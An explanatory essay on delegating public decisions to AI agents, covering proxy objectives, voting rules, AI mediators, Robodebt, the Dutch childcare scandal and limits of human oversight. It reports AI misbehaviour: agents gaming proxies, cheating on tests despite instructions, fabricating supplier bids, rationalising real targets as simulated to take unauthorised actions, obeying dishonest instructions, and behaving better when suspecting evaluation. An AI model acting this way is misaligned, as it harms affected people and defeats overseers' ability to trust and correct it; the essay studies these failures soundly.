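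A simulated vending-machine business is closer to the omission in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's money balance at the end of a simulated year. It therefore leaves out honest dealing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

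### Constraints and early stopping

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between a flawed score, which calls for changing what the system is rewarded for, and a loophole in the system's environment, which calls for fixing a bug or enforcing a rule. The vending business needed a better score, and the compiler task needed a way to stop agents from memorising answers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a very strong constraint, under which the system must leave every omitted good exactly as it is. If the proxy also weighs the remaining goods correctly, raising the proxy also raises the true value. But in the nine-unit case, a system that started from 1, 1 and 7 would have to leave the third good at 7, so the true value would never rise above 4.65. It is also hard to protect many things that nobody has written down. Some researchers instead try to limit a system's overall effect on the world,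 but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do robustly.

Agents may not follow constraints written as instructions. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" or asked agents to do their own work, cheating often fell substantially but didn't stop. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to do its own work. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step. A solver cannot return a plan that breaks a rule in its mathematical model, so a council with a firm limit on walking distance should put that limit in the model rather than only in the agent's instructions.

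Better tests and more training have mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that further training did not correct the problem in small models playing simple text-based games. The models settled on a high-scoring strategy before encountering the safe one.

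Since most of the loss in the nine-unit case comes from the last few units, stopping at "good enough" should help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises. In the compiler run, a search that stopped at half of the visible tests would have kept the genuine compiler, because Codex wrote it first. But that compiler failed most of the hidden tests, so it wouldn't have worked well for users.

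It is also hard to know where to stop, because the proxy can't show when a good it omits starts to decline. A threshold lets through bad plans along with good ones. Requiring a proxy score of at least 3.4 admits the equal split, worth 5.20, but also a split of 6.5, 0.8 and 1.7, worth 4.75.

### Uncertainty, questions and alternatives

An agent can treat its stated goal as evidence of what people want, while allowing that the goal may be incomplete. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the third good matters as much as the others and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. The split with the highest expected value is then 4, 4 and 1, which has a true value of 5.00, compared with 4.24 when the third good gets nothing. If the agent puts the chance at only 10%, the true value is still 4.44. Such an agent may also have a reason to let people correct it, an idea formalized in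 the off-switch model. But the agent can only be uncertain about possibilities it considers. If neither the agent nor its designers have thought of the third good, that good again gets nothing.

People can supply what the stated goal leaves out if the agent consults them as it works. In the interactive version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person sees the current state at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the system off. If the system might destroy a lot of an omitted good for a tiny gain elsewhere, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system wastes nothing. Under that assumption, a proxy that counts the goods people care most about at that moment guarantees an improvement as long as the state changes only slightly, after which people have to choose a proxy again.

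These updates, together with the rule that omitted goods stay fixed, lead to the best state even though no single proxy names every good. In one example, the three goods start at 1, 1 and 7. The person first names only the first and third, and the system evens them out to give 4, 1 and 4, worth 5.00. The person then names the first and second, which gives 2.5, 2.5 and 4, worth 5.16. A third round raises the value to 5.19.

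This works only if people can see how much of each good there is, know what more of each would be worth, and respond before the system has moved too far. A committee that meets once a month cannot respond in time to an agent that revises its plan every hour, unless the agent waits. Current agents also tend to ask questions too early, as they did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

Officials can also ask for several plans and choose among them, as San Francisco's did with school timetables. But a Pareto frontier shows only the trade-offs between goals that someone has named. If it covers just the first two goods, it contains plans such as 9, 0 and 0, or 6, 3 and 0, all of which give the third good nothing. Someone might notice the omission, but it would be safer to ask for plans that score slightly below the best and differ as much as possible, since these might then include 4, 4 and 1 as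 well as 4.5, 4.5 and 0.

### Combining many people's goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has one person with consistent preferences, while a city has many people who disagree. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The conditions are that the group must prefer A to B if everyone does, that its order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, and that no one person's ranking may always decide the result.

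Majority voting can fail because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one resident ranks three bus plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Giving points for each place breaks the circle but creates another problem. Suppose three residents prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add plan C, which A's supporters rank last and B's supporters rank between B and A. With two points for first place and one for second, B beats A 7 to 6, even though nobody changed their mind about A and B and everyone thinks C is worse than B.

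*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) adds that ranked voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, unless the rule has other drawbacks, such as letting one person dictate the result or restricting the options. A system could instead add up how strongly people feel, but *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward exaggeration. An agent can apply any of these rules, but deciding which defect to accept is a political choice.

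### A redistribution rule put to a vote

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a money-sharing rule that people would vote for. In their game, each of four players received coins every round and chose how many to put into a common fund. One player got ten coins, and the other three got between two and ten each. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

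Under an equal split, players have an incentive to keep their coins, because each coin they contribute returns only 0.4 to them (1.6 divided by four). Paying players in proportion to what they contribute removes that incentive but preserves the initial inequality. A third rule pays players according to the share of their own coins they contribute, so giving two coins out of two counts as much as giving ten out of ten.

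The researchers trained simulated players to imitate real ones, then trained the AI to win the simulated players' votes. New human players tried the AI's rule and one rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. The AI's rule won 513 of 776 votes (66%) against the equal split, 450 of 740 (61%) against the proportional rule, and 951 of 1,744 (55%) against the third rule. When starting coins were most unequal, it had no reliable advantage over the third rule. The AI's rule was similar to the third rule, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

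The AI's rule also beat human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. Of 244 players, 62% preferred the AI's rule. A second AI-designed rule did worse because the researchers had trained it on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. It favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the richest stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

Votes are a proxy too, since a majority can vote for a rule that is unfair to a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this, and say it was less of a concern in their game because the poorer players were the majority. The players learned each rule by playing under it and didn't know who had designed it. They might have voted differently if they had known. The researchers reject "AI government" and would leave it to elected people to put policies into practice.

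Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, changed the objective from votes to the total money players took home from a shared pool that could run out. The AI's rule produced about 150% more than the best of three simple rules and left players less unequal than that rule did. The researchers then studied the AI's rule and wrote a simpler one that people could understand, which performed about as well and was more popular. A public body may therefore be able to use AI to find a good rule and then adopt a version it can explain. A later simulation, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), also found drawbacks in both purely equal and purely proportional sharing, though it did not test people.

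### An AI mediator for group statements

AI can also help earlier, while people are still working out what they want. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, involving 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of about five, people privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule chose a winner from the predictions. The machine repeated this process to produce several statements. The members ranked these themselves and criticised the top one, and the machine then wrote revised versions.

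In 75 other groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the others preferred. The others chose the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI is better than an experienced mediator.

Groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Members' own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

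The researchers got similar results with a representative sample of 200 people in an online citizens' assembly. They found some evidence that opinions shifted in a common direction across groups on five of the assembly's nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on a well-written but misinformed statement.

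Critics have questioned the system's aim more than its statistics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. A system that is named after Habermas but optimises for agreement might therefore undermine the kind of discussion he favoured. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

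Goodhart's law raises a related concern, because a statement could win approval by being vague about what divides people. Outside judges rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, which is some evidence against this, but a system trained much harder to win approval might do worse. Google DeepMind researchers led both the sharing and mediation experiments, so replication by other groups would be especially useful.

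### Forming a goal and choosing one

A mediator helps people form a goal if they can read its drafts, object to them and vote on the result, but it is choosing for them if its predictions replace their votes. The Habermas Machine could easily be used this way, since it already predicts how each member will rank the drafts. But people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of the discussions, and a system that collected only their opening opinions would have missed those changes.

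*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, on the grounds that faster mediators do not reduce the time people spend reading, writing and coming back to a discussion. This could include people who have no time to take part, but the people represented would not hear the arguments that might change their minds.

The number of AI participants may matter too. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and agents had to agree on how to describe abstract shapes. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they adapted to the people, and agreement was stronger than in all-human groups, but when they made up a large share, the people adapted to them. Opinions about policy may be harder to shift than descriptions of shapes, but a council could still reduce the risk of people adapting to the AI by keeping AI participants few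 and clearly labelled.

Deliberation among people can be very slow. Tessler and colleagues give the example of the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, where it took 20 years of repeated consultations to reach a widely praised formula with ten variables. An AI mediator could have sped up the summarising and redrafting, but patients, doctors and the public would still have needed time to decide how to weigh a long wait against the years of life a transplant is likely to add.

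## The risks of delegating judgement

After people agree on a goal, someone still has to apply it to individual cases. A benefits agency may have a clear rule against hiding income and then meet a claimant who reported a wage late because they were in hospital. Deciding whether this claimant deserves to lose the payment takes judgement, while stopping the payment only carries out that decision. An agency that automates its payments can easily hand over the judgement too, without ever deciding to.

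### Screening a million people

Suppose the agency screens one million people on benefits, of whom 1% are committing fraud. Its test catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudsters and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest claimants. About 85% of the 58,500 people flagged are innocent.

The test sounds accurate, but honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If a share p of claimants commit fraud, and the test catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, the proportion of flagged people who are guilty is

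sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Even if the test caught every fraudster, 83% of the people it flagged would still be innocent. For even half of the flagged people to be guilty, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of honest people.

The harm depends on what the agency does with a flag. If a caseworker spends half an hour checking each one, most innocent people lose a little time, and the agency needs about 18 full-time staff for a year. If the agency saves the cost of those staff by sending repayment demands automatically, it treats weak evidence as proof. A second test with the same error rates would cut the share of flagged people who are innocent to 23%, if its errors were independent of the first test's. A test that used the same faulty records would probably repeat the first test's errors.

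Calculation cannot determine whether it is acceptable to trouble 5.5 honest people for each fraudster. A clerk who misjudges this harms the people on one caseload, but software can apply the same mistake to the whole country in a morning.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme could estimate fortnightly income by spreading the annual figure evenly. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six, averaging would assign them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported earning nothing.

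Officials had used averaging before. According to BTW Media, the changes that mattered were the scale, the online process and the expectation that recipients would enter their old pay details or get records from past employers. If they didn't, the system could use the average instead. The Law Society Journal reports that by the end of 2016 the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

The Australian Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims A$475 million on top of a 2020 settlement, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The lawyers administering the new money expected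 to start paying it before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

The software calculated averages correctly, but its design was flawed because it treated an average as evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight and had no reliable way to detect irregular work. Officials were responsible for that design and for keeping it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the government persisted with the scheme for three years after heavy public criticism in 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued.

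Some officials also misled the people who might have stopped robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled another department during work on the Cabinet submission and a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct. A separate taskforce found that 12 public servants broke their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

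IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that one lawyer summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A caseworker with time to look would probably have spotted many of the seasonal workers. But plenty of people had authority over the process, and some of them already knew about the complaints.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and reclaimed it if they turned out not to qualify. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It ruled this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality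 data. Amnesty International reported the same year that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications were not told the reasons for the scores.

Officials used the model to help decide which parents to suspect, but people had chosen its inputs and set the penalties. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove they had paid a few hundred euros of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance, often many thousands of euros. They also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they labelled as seriously at fault. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

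A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the state has since recognised many more. Removing the nationality indicator from the risk model would have made the selection of families fairer, but those selected would have faced the same ruinous bills.

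### From fixed rules to agents

Robodebt used a formula and the Dutch tax administration used a risk score. Neither program could ask a question or read a letter, but an AI agent can do both. An agent might have avoided many of Robodebt's false debts, because it could see from a claimant's payslips that the work was seasonal and close the case.

Agents can operate at the same scale and shift work onto claimants in the same way. An agent can request old payslips from 400,000 people at almost no cost to the agency, and those least able to find them will suffer most. Anyone who understood income averaging could show from a single example why the formula was wrong for everybody with irregular earnings. An agent that weighs each case separately would produce 400,000 different explanations, and a faulty pattern in them would be much harder to prove.

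Robodebt was also a budget measure, and officials under pressure to save money may not look closely at how it is saved. Experiments suggest that delegation makes it easier to avoid looking.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid 597 people according to ten die rolls that only they could see, at one cent per point. Among those who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

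| How people delegated | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Stated which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

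The researchers argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when you roll a two". Similarly, a manager can tell an agent to maximise recovered debt without telling it to ignore seasonal workers. The experiment involved a few cents and no obvious victim, so we can't use the percentages to predict how managers would behave, but they show how much the form of the instruction matters.

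Delegating to a machine did not make people more dishonest in every setting. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions to a machine and to a person. The difference was also small when the task was to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. People wanted machines to declare 83% of their income and human helpers to declare 85%.

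The human and machine helpers differed much more. When told to cheat fully, people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. These were models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates are a poor guide to agents now in use. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating reduced it most, and a general reminder about fairness had less effect. A department that replaces its clerks with agents may therefore lose a safeguard it didn't know it relied on, because some clerks would have refused dishonest instructions that the agents might carry out.

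### Agents that explained away the evidence

Newer agents have misbehaved without anyone asking them to. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models, working on cybersecurity exercises, gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake meant that they did. The models then had to judge whether their permission to attack covered the systems they had found.

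The three models judged badly in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. An internal research model stopped when it realised its mistake, but it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the situation.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After further tests it changed its view, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When Anthropic edited the record to make the real setting clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and gave up only when the evidence was unambiguous.

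The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar conduct in a separate exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for Mythos 5. The institute says that no real-world harm resulted.

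In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation. They varied the evidence, then either let a model continue or asked it directly about the person affected. Six of the seven models often went ahead in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm a real person. In the runs where they went ahead, they had considered such harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the person was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. Careless reasoning would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

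A benefits agency might test an AI agent by asking how it would treat a claimant in hospital, and get a humane answer. These results suggest that the answer may not predict what the agent does late in a long task, when the humane choice gets in the way of finishing.

The tests were unusual, though, because the models had been told to attack something and some of their normal safeguards were off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models also do better. In a simulated version of the problem, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, some of the improvement in the newest models may come from their suspecting that they are being tested. If so, it might not last outside tests.

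### Many organisations, one model

When many organisations use the same model, its mistakes fall on the same people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 5% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use one model with the same instructions and the same application form, the chance is 5%.

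Sharing a model need not change the total number of errors. If 100,000 suitable people apply to every employer, the employers make 50,000 wrong rejections in either case. When the errors are independent, they are spread over about 40,000 people, nearly all of whom can still get a job with another employer. With the shared model, every employer rejects the same 5,000 people.

Buying models from different companies may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. This is probably because developers train models on much of the same text with similar methods.

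Shared errors are also harder to notice, because no office gets a different answer that might lead someone to check. The Australian tribunals could reject income averaging because they worked out each case for themselves. An appeal body that used the same model as the benefits agency would be much more likely to confirm the mistake.

A shared model does have advantages. Two people in the same situation get the same answer wherever they live, and one correction can fix a fault everywhere. Mixing models brings another difficulty. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates it with a fishing fleet in which ninety boats turn back to protect some whales, and only the ten that carry on come home with a catch. In the same way, agents that respect a limit could lose out to agents that don't. This matters where agents compete, but it matters much less for a benefits office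 and its appeal body, which have good reason to use different models.

### Reasons from someone answerable

Some objections to machine judgement would apply even if machines were rarely wrong. One is that people are owed reasons for decisions that harm them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations to plan around the rules they live under and to contest mistakes. A Dutch parent accused of fraud could hardly dispute the charge without knowing what had looked fraudulent.

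An agent can write an explanation for every claimant, which many Dutch parents never received. But the explanation may not give the real reasons for the decision, as the cybersecurity tests suggest. Officials also give false reasons, as two did over Robodebt, but investigators could summon them, compare their evidence with the documents and publish findings against them. An agent has no career or reputation to lose, and people who make this objection want reasons from someone who can be blamed for them.

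Responsibility could instead stay with the official who chose to use the agent, and some laws already require public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. This works well for the policy as a whole but less well for one claimant among 58,500, because the official may know nothing about that person's case, even though they can defend the choice of agent.

The other main objection is that moral questions have no agreed test. Later events will show whether a forecast of how many claimants will repay a debt was right, but not whether a hospital stay excused a late report. Developers can train an agent to give answers that people approve of, but people may approve of an answer because it is well worded. Developers can also check whether the agent changes its decision when only the claimant's name changes. Checks like this can expose bad judgement, but an agent could pass them all and still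 be consistently harsh.

There is no agreed test of human judges' moral views either. Societies give judges authority through appointments, elections and appeals, without first proving that those views are correct. A parliament could in principle authorise an agent too. The objection is strongest against giving an agent authority merely because it has done well on other kinds of problem.

The economist Daron Acemoglu writes in the Gulf Times that people learn and gain a sense of purpose by making decisions themselves. He also fears that when interests conflict, developers could train agents to refuse every compromise, which most people lack the nerve to do. If the agent only advised, a person could still compromise. It is far from certain that agents would behave this way, since nearly all of Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 agents with conflicting goals ended in a truce. But a benefits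 agency that rewarded an agent only for recovering money would push it towards refusing compromise.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Defenders of machine judgement can reply that human judgement is often worse than people think. The classic comparison is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of questions such as how well a student would do or whether a prisoner released on parole would reoffend. Each study compared experts' judgement with a simple statistical rule that combined a few facts in a fixed way. The rule did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

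Later research supports Meehl. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. The statistical predictions were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts' were clearly better in only 6% to 16%. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same result for the same file, while an expert who sees it twice may reach two different conclusions.

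Meehl also saw that a formula can miss a decisive fact. If it predicts from someone's habits that they will go to the cinema on Friday, anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. But experts too often believe they have found such an exception, and they lose accuracy by overriding the formula when they shouldn't. A language-model agent might do better than either the formula or the expert, because it can read about facts the formula leaves out, such as the broken leg.

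The best-known modern comparison concerns bail, where American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. A fair comparison is difficult because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. But similar defendants come before strict and lenient judges largely by chance, so the researchers took the people lenient judges had released and asked which of them the algorithm would have jailed to match a stricter judge's jailing rate.

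Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In the simulation, following the algorithm could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. The researchers found that such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. These gains are simulated, and judges may not follow an algorithm's advice, but the gains are too large to dismiss out of respect for judicial experience.

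### When people disagree about values

The bail study shows that better predictions can improve a decision whose aim is settled. It can't determine whether New York should use the improvement to reduce missed hearings or to jail fewer people.

Suppose p is the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing, C is the harm a missed hearing does, and L is the harm of jailing the defendant. If jail prevents the missed hearing, releasing the defendant does less harm when pC < L, or

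p < L/C.

If a defendant has a 40% risk of missing a hearing, someone who thinks jail does 60% as much harm as a missed hearing will release the defendant, while someone who thinks jail does 20% as much harm will not. A better estimate of the risk helps both people act on their own values, so Meehl's argument applies whichever of them is right. But even if the algorithm's estimate were exact, they would still disagree about this defendant.

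Deciding what counts as a fair prediction also involves values. Suppose 10% of claims in one district are wrong and 20% in another. A test catches 90% of the wrong claims in both, and half of the people it flags in each district have made a wrong claim. Among 1,000 claimants in the first district, it flags 90 of the 900 honest ones, or 10%. In the second, it flags 180 of 800, or 22.5%. A flag is equally reliable in both districts, but an honest person in the second is more than twice as likely to get one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that, except in special cases, no risk score can satisfy both ideas of fairness when the underlying rates differ, so somebody has to choose between them.

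Consistency is the statistical rule's great strength, but it is only as good as the standard being applied. It protects claimants from the bad luck of getting a harsh official. But under the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, perfectly consistent enforcement would have ruined every family it reached, while a more lenient official might have spared some of them.

An agent may well become better than a clerk at finding out whether a claimant was in hospital, and at predicting whether that person will report on time next year. But whether the hospital stay excuses the late report depends on what the deadline is for and how much hardship is acceptable in enforcing it. The agent's good predictions give people who disagree about those questions no reason to defer to it.

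## What human overseers can and cannot catch

If people keep making the judgements about hospital stays and late reports, they have to do so while agents do most of the work. The usual proposal is to keep a person "in the loop" to approve an agent's decisions or stop them. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and one lawyer concluded from Robodebt that a person should be kept in the loop. How much protection this gives depends on what the person can notice and what happens when they object.

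An official reviewing an agent's decision to stop a claimant's payment needs time to read the file, and the file has to include the relevant evidence, such as a hospital letter. The official must also know the benefit rules well enough to spot a mistake without the agent's help. Finally, they need the authority to refuse and a reason to use it, which they may lack if their manager judges them by how many cases they close. In the Dutch childcare case, the reviewing officials lacked information. The Australian tribunals had the information and the skill, but could rule on only one debt at a time. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, likewise treat control as meaningful only if people can understand a system's decisions, intervene effectively and trace responsibility afterwards.

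Agents make it harder to give overseers the information they need to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action. Emailing a spreadsheet to a contractor looks harmless to an official who doesn't know that the agent pasted claimants' addresses into it an hour earlier.

### More work than reviewers have hours

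The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem produced about 2,700 theorems a day, which a program checked. Suppose a public body's agents produced as many pieces of work a day and people had to check them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found that people who caught a hidden error in an agent's code spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task. At that pace, checking 2,700 pieces would take 486 hours. If each reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the body would need 81 reviewers working every day of the week. One reviewer could check 33 pieces a day, or about 1.2% of the agents' daily output.

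The 10.8 minutes include instructing the agent, so review alone might be quicker, but each task was one short function, much smaller than a benefits case. If reviewers took 5.8 minutes per piece, only 44 would be needed, but that is the average time spent by the people who missed the error.

### Policies that assume oversight works

Green (2021; final version 2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some insist that officials keep discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the false assurance of oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable.

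One reason people miss a machine's errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept its suggestions even when they are wrong. An official who sees "high risk" beside a name may look for reasons to agree and stop once they find one. People also reject good advice, so telling officials to be more sceptical would not necessarily improve their decisions.

The arithmetic gets harder for the overseer as the machine improves. Suppose an agent is right a share a of the time, and the overseer corrects a share d of its errors but wrongly overturns a share w of its correct answers. Oversight raises accuracy only if

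(1 − a)d > aw.

If an agent is right 99% of the time, an overseer who corrects half of its errors but overturns 1% of its correct answers makes the results slightly worse. In every 10,000 cases, the overseer fixes 50 errors and introduces 99. The oversight may still be worthwhile if the agent's errors are disastrous and wrongly refusing a correct answer only causes a delay, so an agency should consider how much harm each kind of mistake does as well as how often it happens.

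### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

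The average hides large differences. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
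| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People who did little better than guessing on hotel reviews had no sound basis for overruling the AI. This is discouraging for problems too complex for people, because the AI will often be better at them than its overseers are.

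Combining people and AI reduced performance when people had to choose among fixed options, as an official does when approving or refusing a payment. Combinations did better on open-ended work such as writing, although the average gain could have been due to chance. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which may work better than having both make the same decision.

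The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly tested people receiving advice, not supervising agents. They may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that told participants whether their answers were right. When people got both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, the person and AI together tended to do better than either alone. When people got explanations but no feedback, the pair clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. No study had varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

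*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, is also more favourable. Most of the studies reported benefits from combining clinicians and AI, but they usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes. It is also easier for the combination to beat a doctor working alone than to beat both the doctor and the AI working separately.

### People supervising agents

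Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to each write six short programs with a coding agent. Without telling them, the researchers had the agent return correct code on some tasks, code that visibly failed a check on others, and code with a silent defect on the rest. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

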